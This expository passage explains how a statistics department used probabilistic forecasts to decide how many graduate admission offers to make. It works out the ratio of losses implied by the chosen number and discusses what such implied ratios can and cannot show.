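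In 2010 Raftery replaced the expected numbers with probabilities. He asked each member of staff how many research positions they were likely to have, and estimated most of the other quantities from past records. A computer then simulated the next year many times for each possible number of offers, to find how many teaching positions the department would lose. Negative numbers are students without funding. The chances below are approximate, and the implied ratio compares the loss from one lost position with the loss from one unfunded student:

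| Offers | Raftery's description | Median number of positions lost | Chance of losing any | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Very conservative | 3 | 90% | 1 to 9 |
| 17 | Conservative | 1 | 67% | 1 to 2 |
| 20 | Break-even | 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 23 | Bold | −2 | 33% | 2 to 1 |
| 30 | Very bold | −5 | 10% | 9 to 1 |

The head of the department chose 23. Nobody wrote down a loss function, although everyone involved was a trained statistician. Raftery says the forecast distributions alone gave the department head enough information. In hindsight, he thought one could argue that the choice treated a lost position as twice as bad as an unfunded student.

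The two to one follows from considering one more offer. If a student accepts it, the department gains when it would otherwise have lost a position, which has a chance of one in three with 23 offers. Otherwise, with a chance of two in three, it has another student to find money for. The number of offers is best when these balance, so

$$\frac{\text{loss from a lost position}}{\text{loss from an unfunded student}}=\frac{2/3}{1/3}=2.$$

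The chance that the student accepts appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

The department head may not have had exactly this ratio in mind. If the choice was only between the five rows of the table, and the chance of losing a position falls evenly from one row to the next, then 23 is the best choice for any ratio between about 1.4 and 3.6. Below that range 20 is better than 23, and above it 30 is better. Raftery's labels may also have influenced the choice, since "bold" sounds more attractive than a two-in-three chance of having no positions to spare.

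An implied ratio does not always reflect a preference, and under the old method it came from a poor forecast. The department was losing four positions a year, which is worse than the median result for 12 offers in the table, where the implied ratio is 1 to 9. Taken literally, this means the department was acting as if an unfunded student were at least nine times as bad as a lost position. Nobody seems to have believed this, and the department changed its method because it was unhappy with the results.

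The British government may have bought extra capacity because it valued electricity more highly than the survey found, or because it compared winters using a method that nobody would choose if they saw its effect on expected costs. Both explanations fit the amount bought, so an observer would have to ask the ministers which is correct.

The department funded everyone who accepted one of the 23 offers, and by 2014 it had used the method four years in a row, though Raftery describes the outcome only for the first. With 23 offers, the forecast gave a one in ten chance of six or more unfunded students. If that had happened, the choice would have looked reckless, although it would have been just as reasonable in December. The five years before 2010 are better evidence, because the department lost several positions a year on average, which is hard to explain by bad luck alone. They show that the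 old method made too few offers, but not whether 23 was better than 21 or 25. To answer that, the department would have needed to state the ratio, which it could have got by asking its head.
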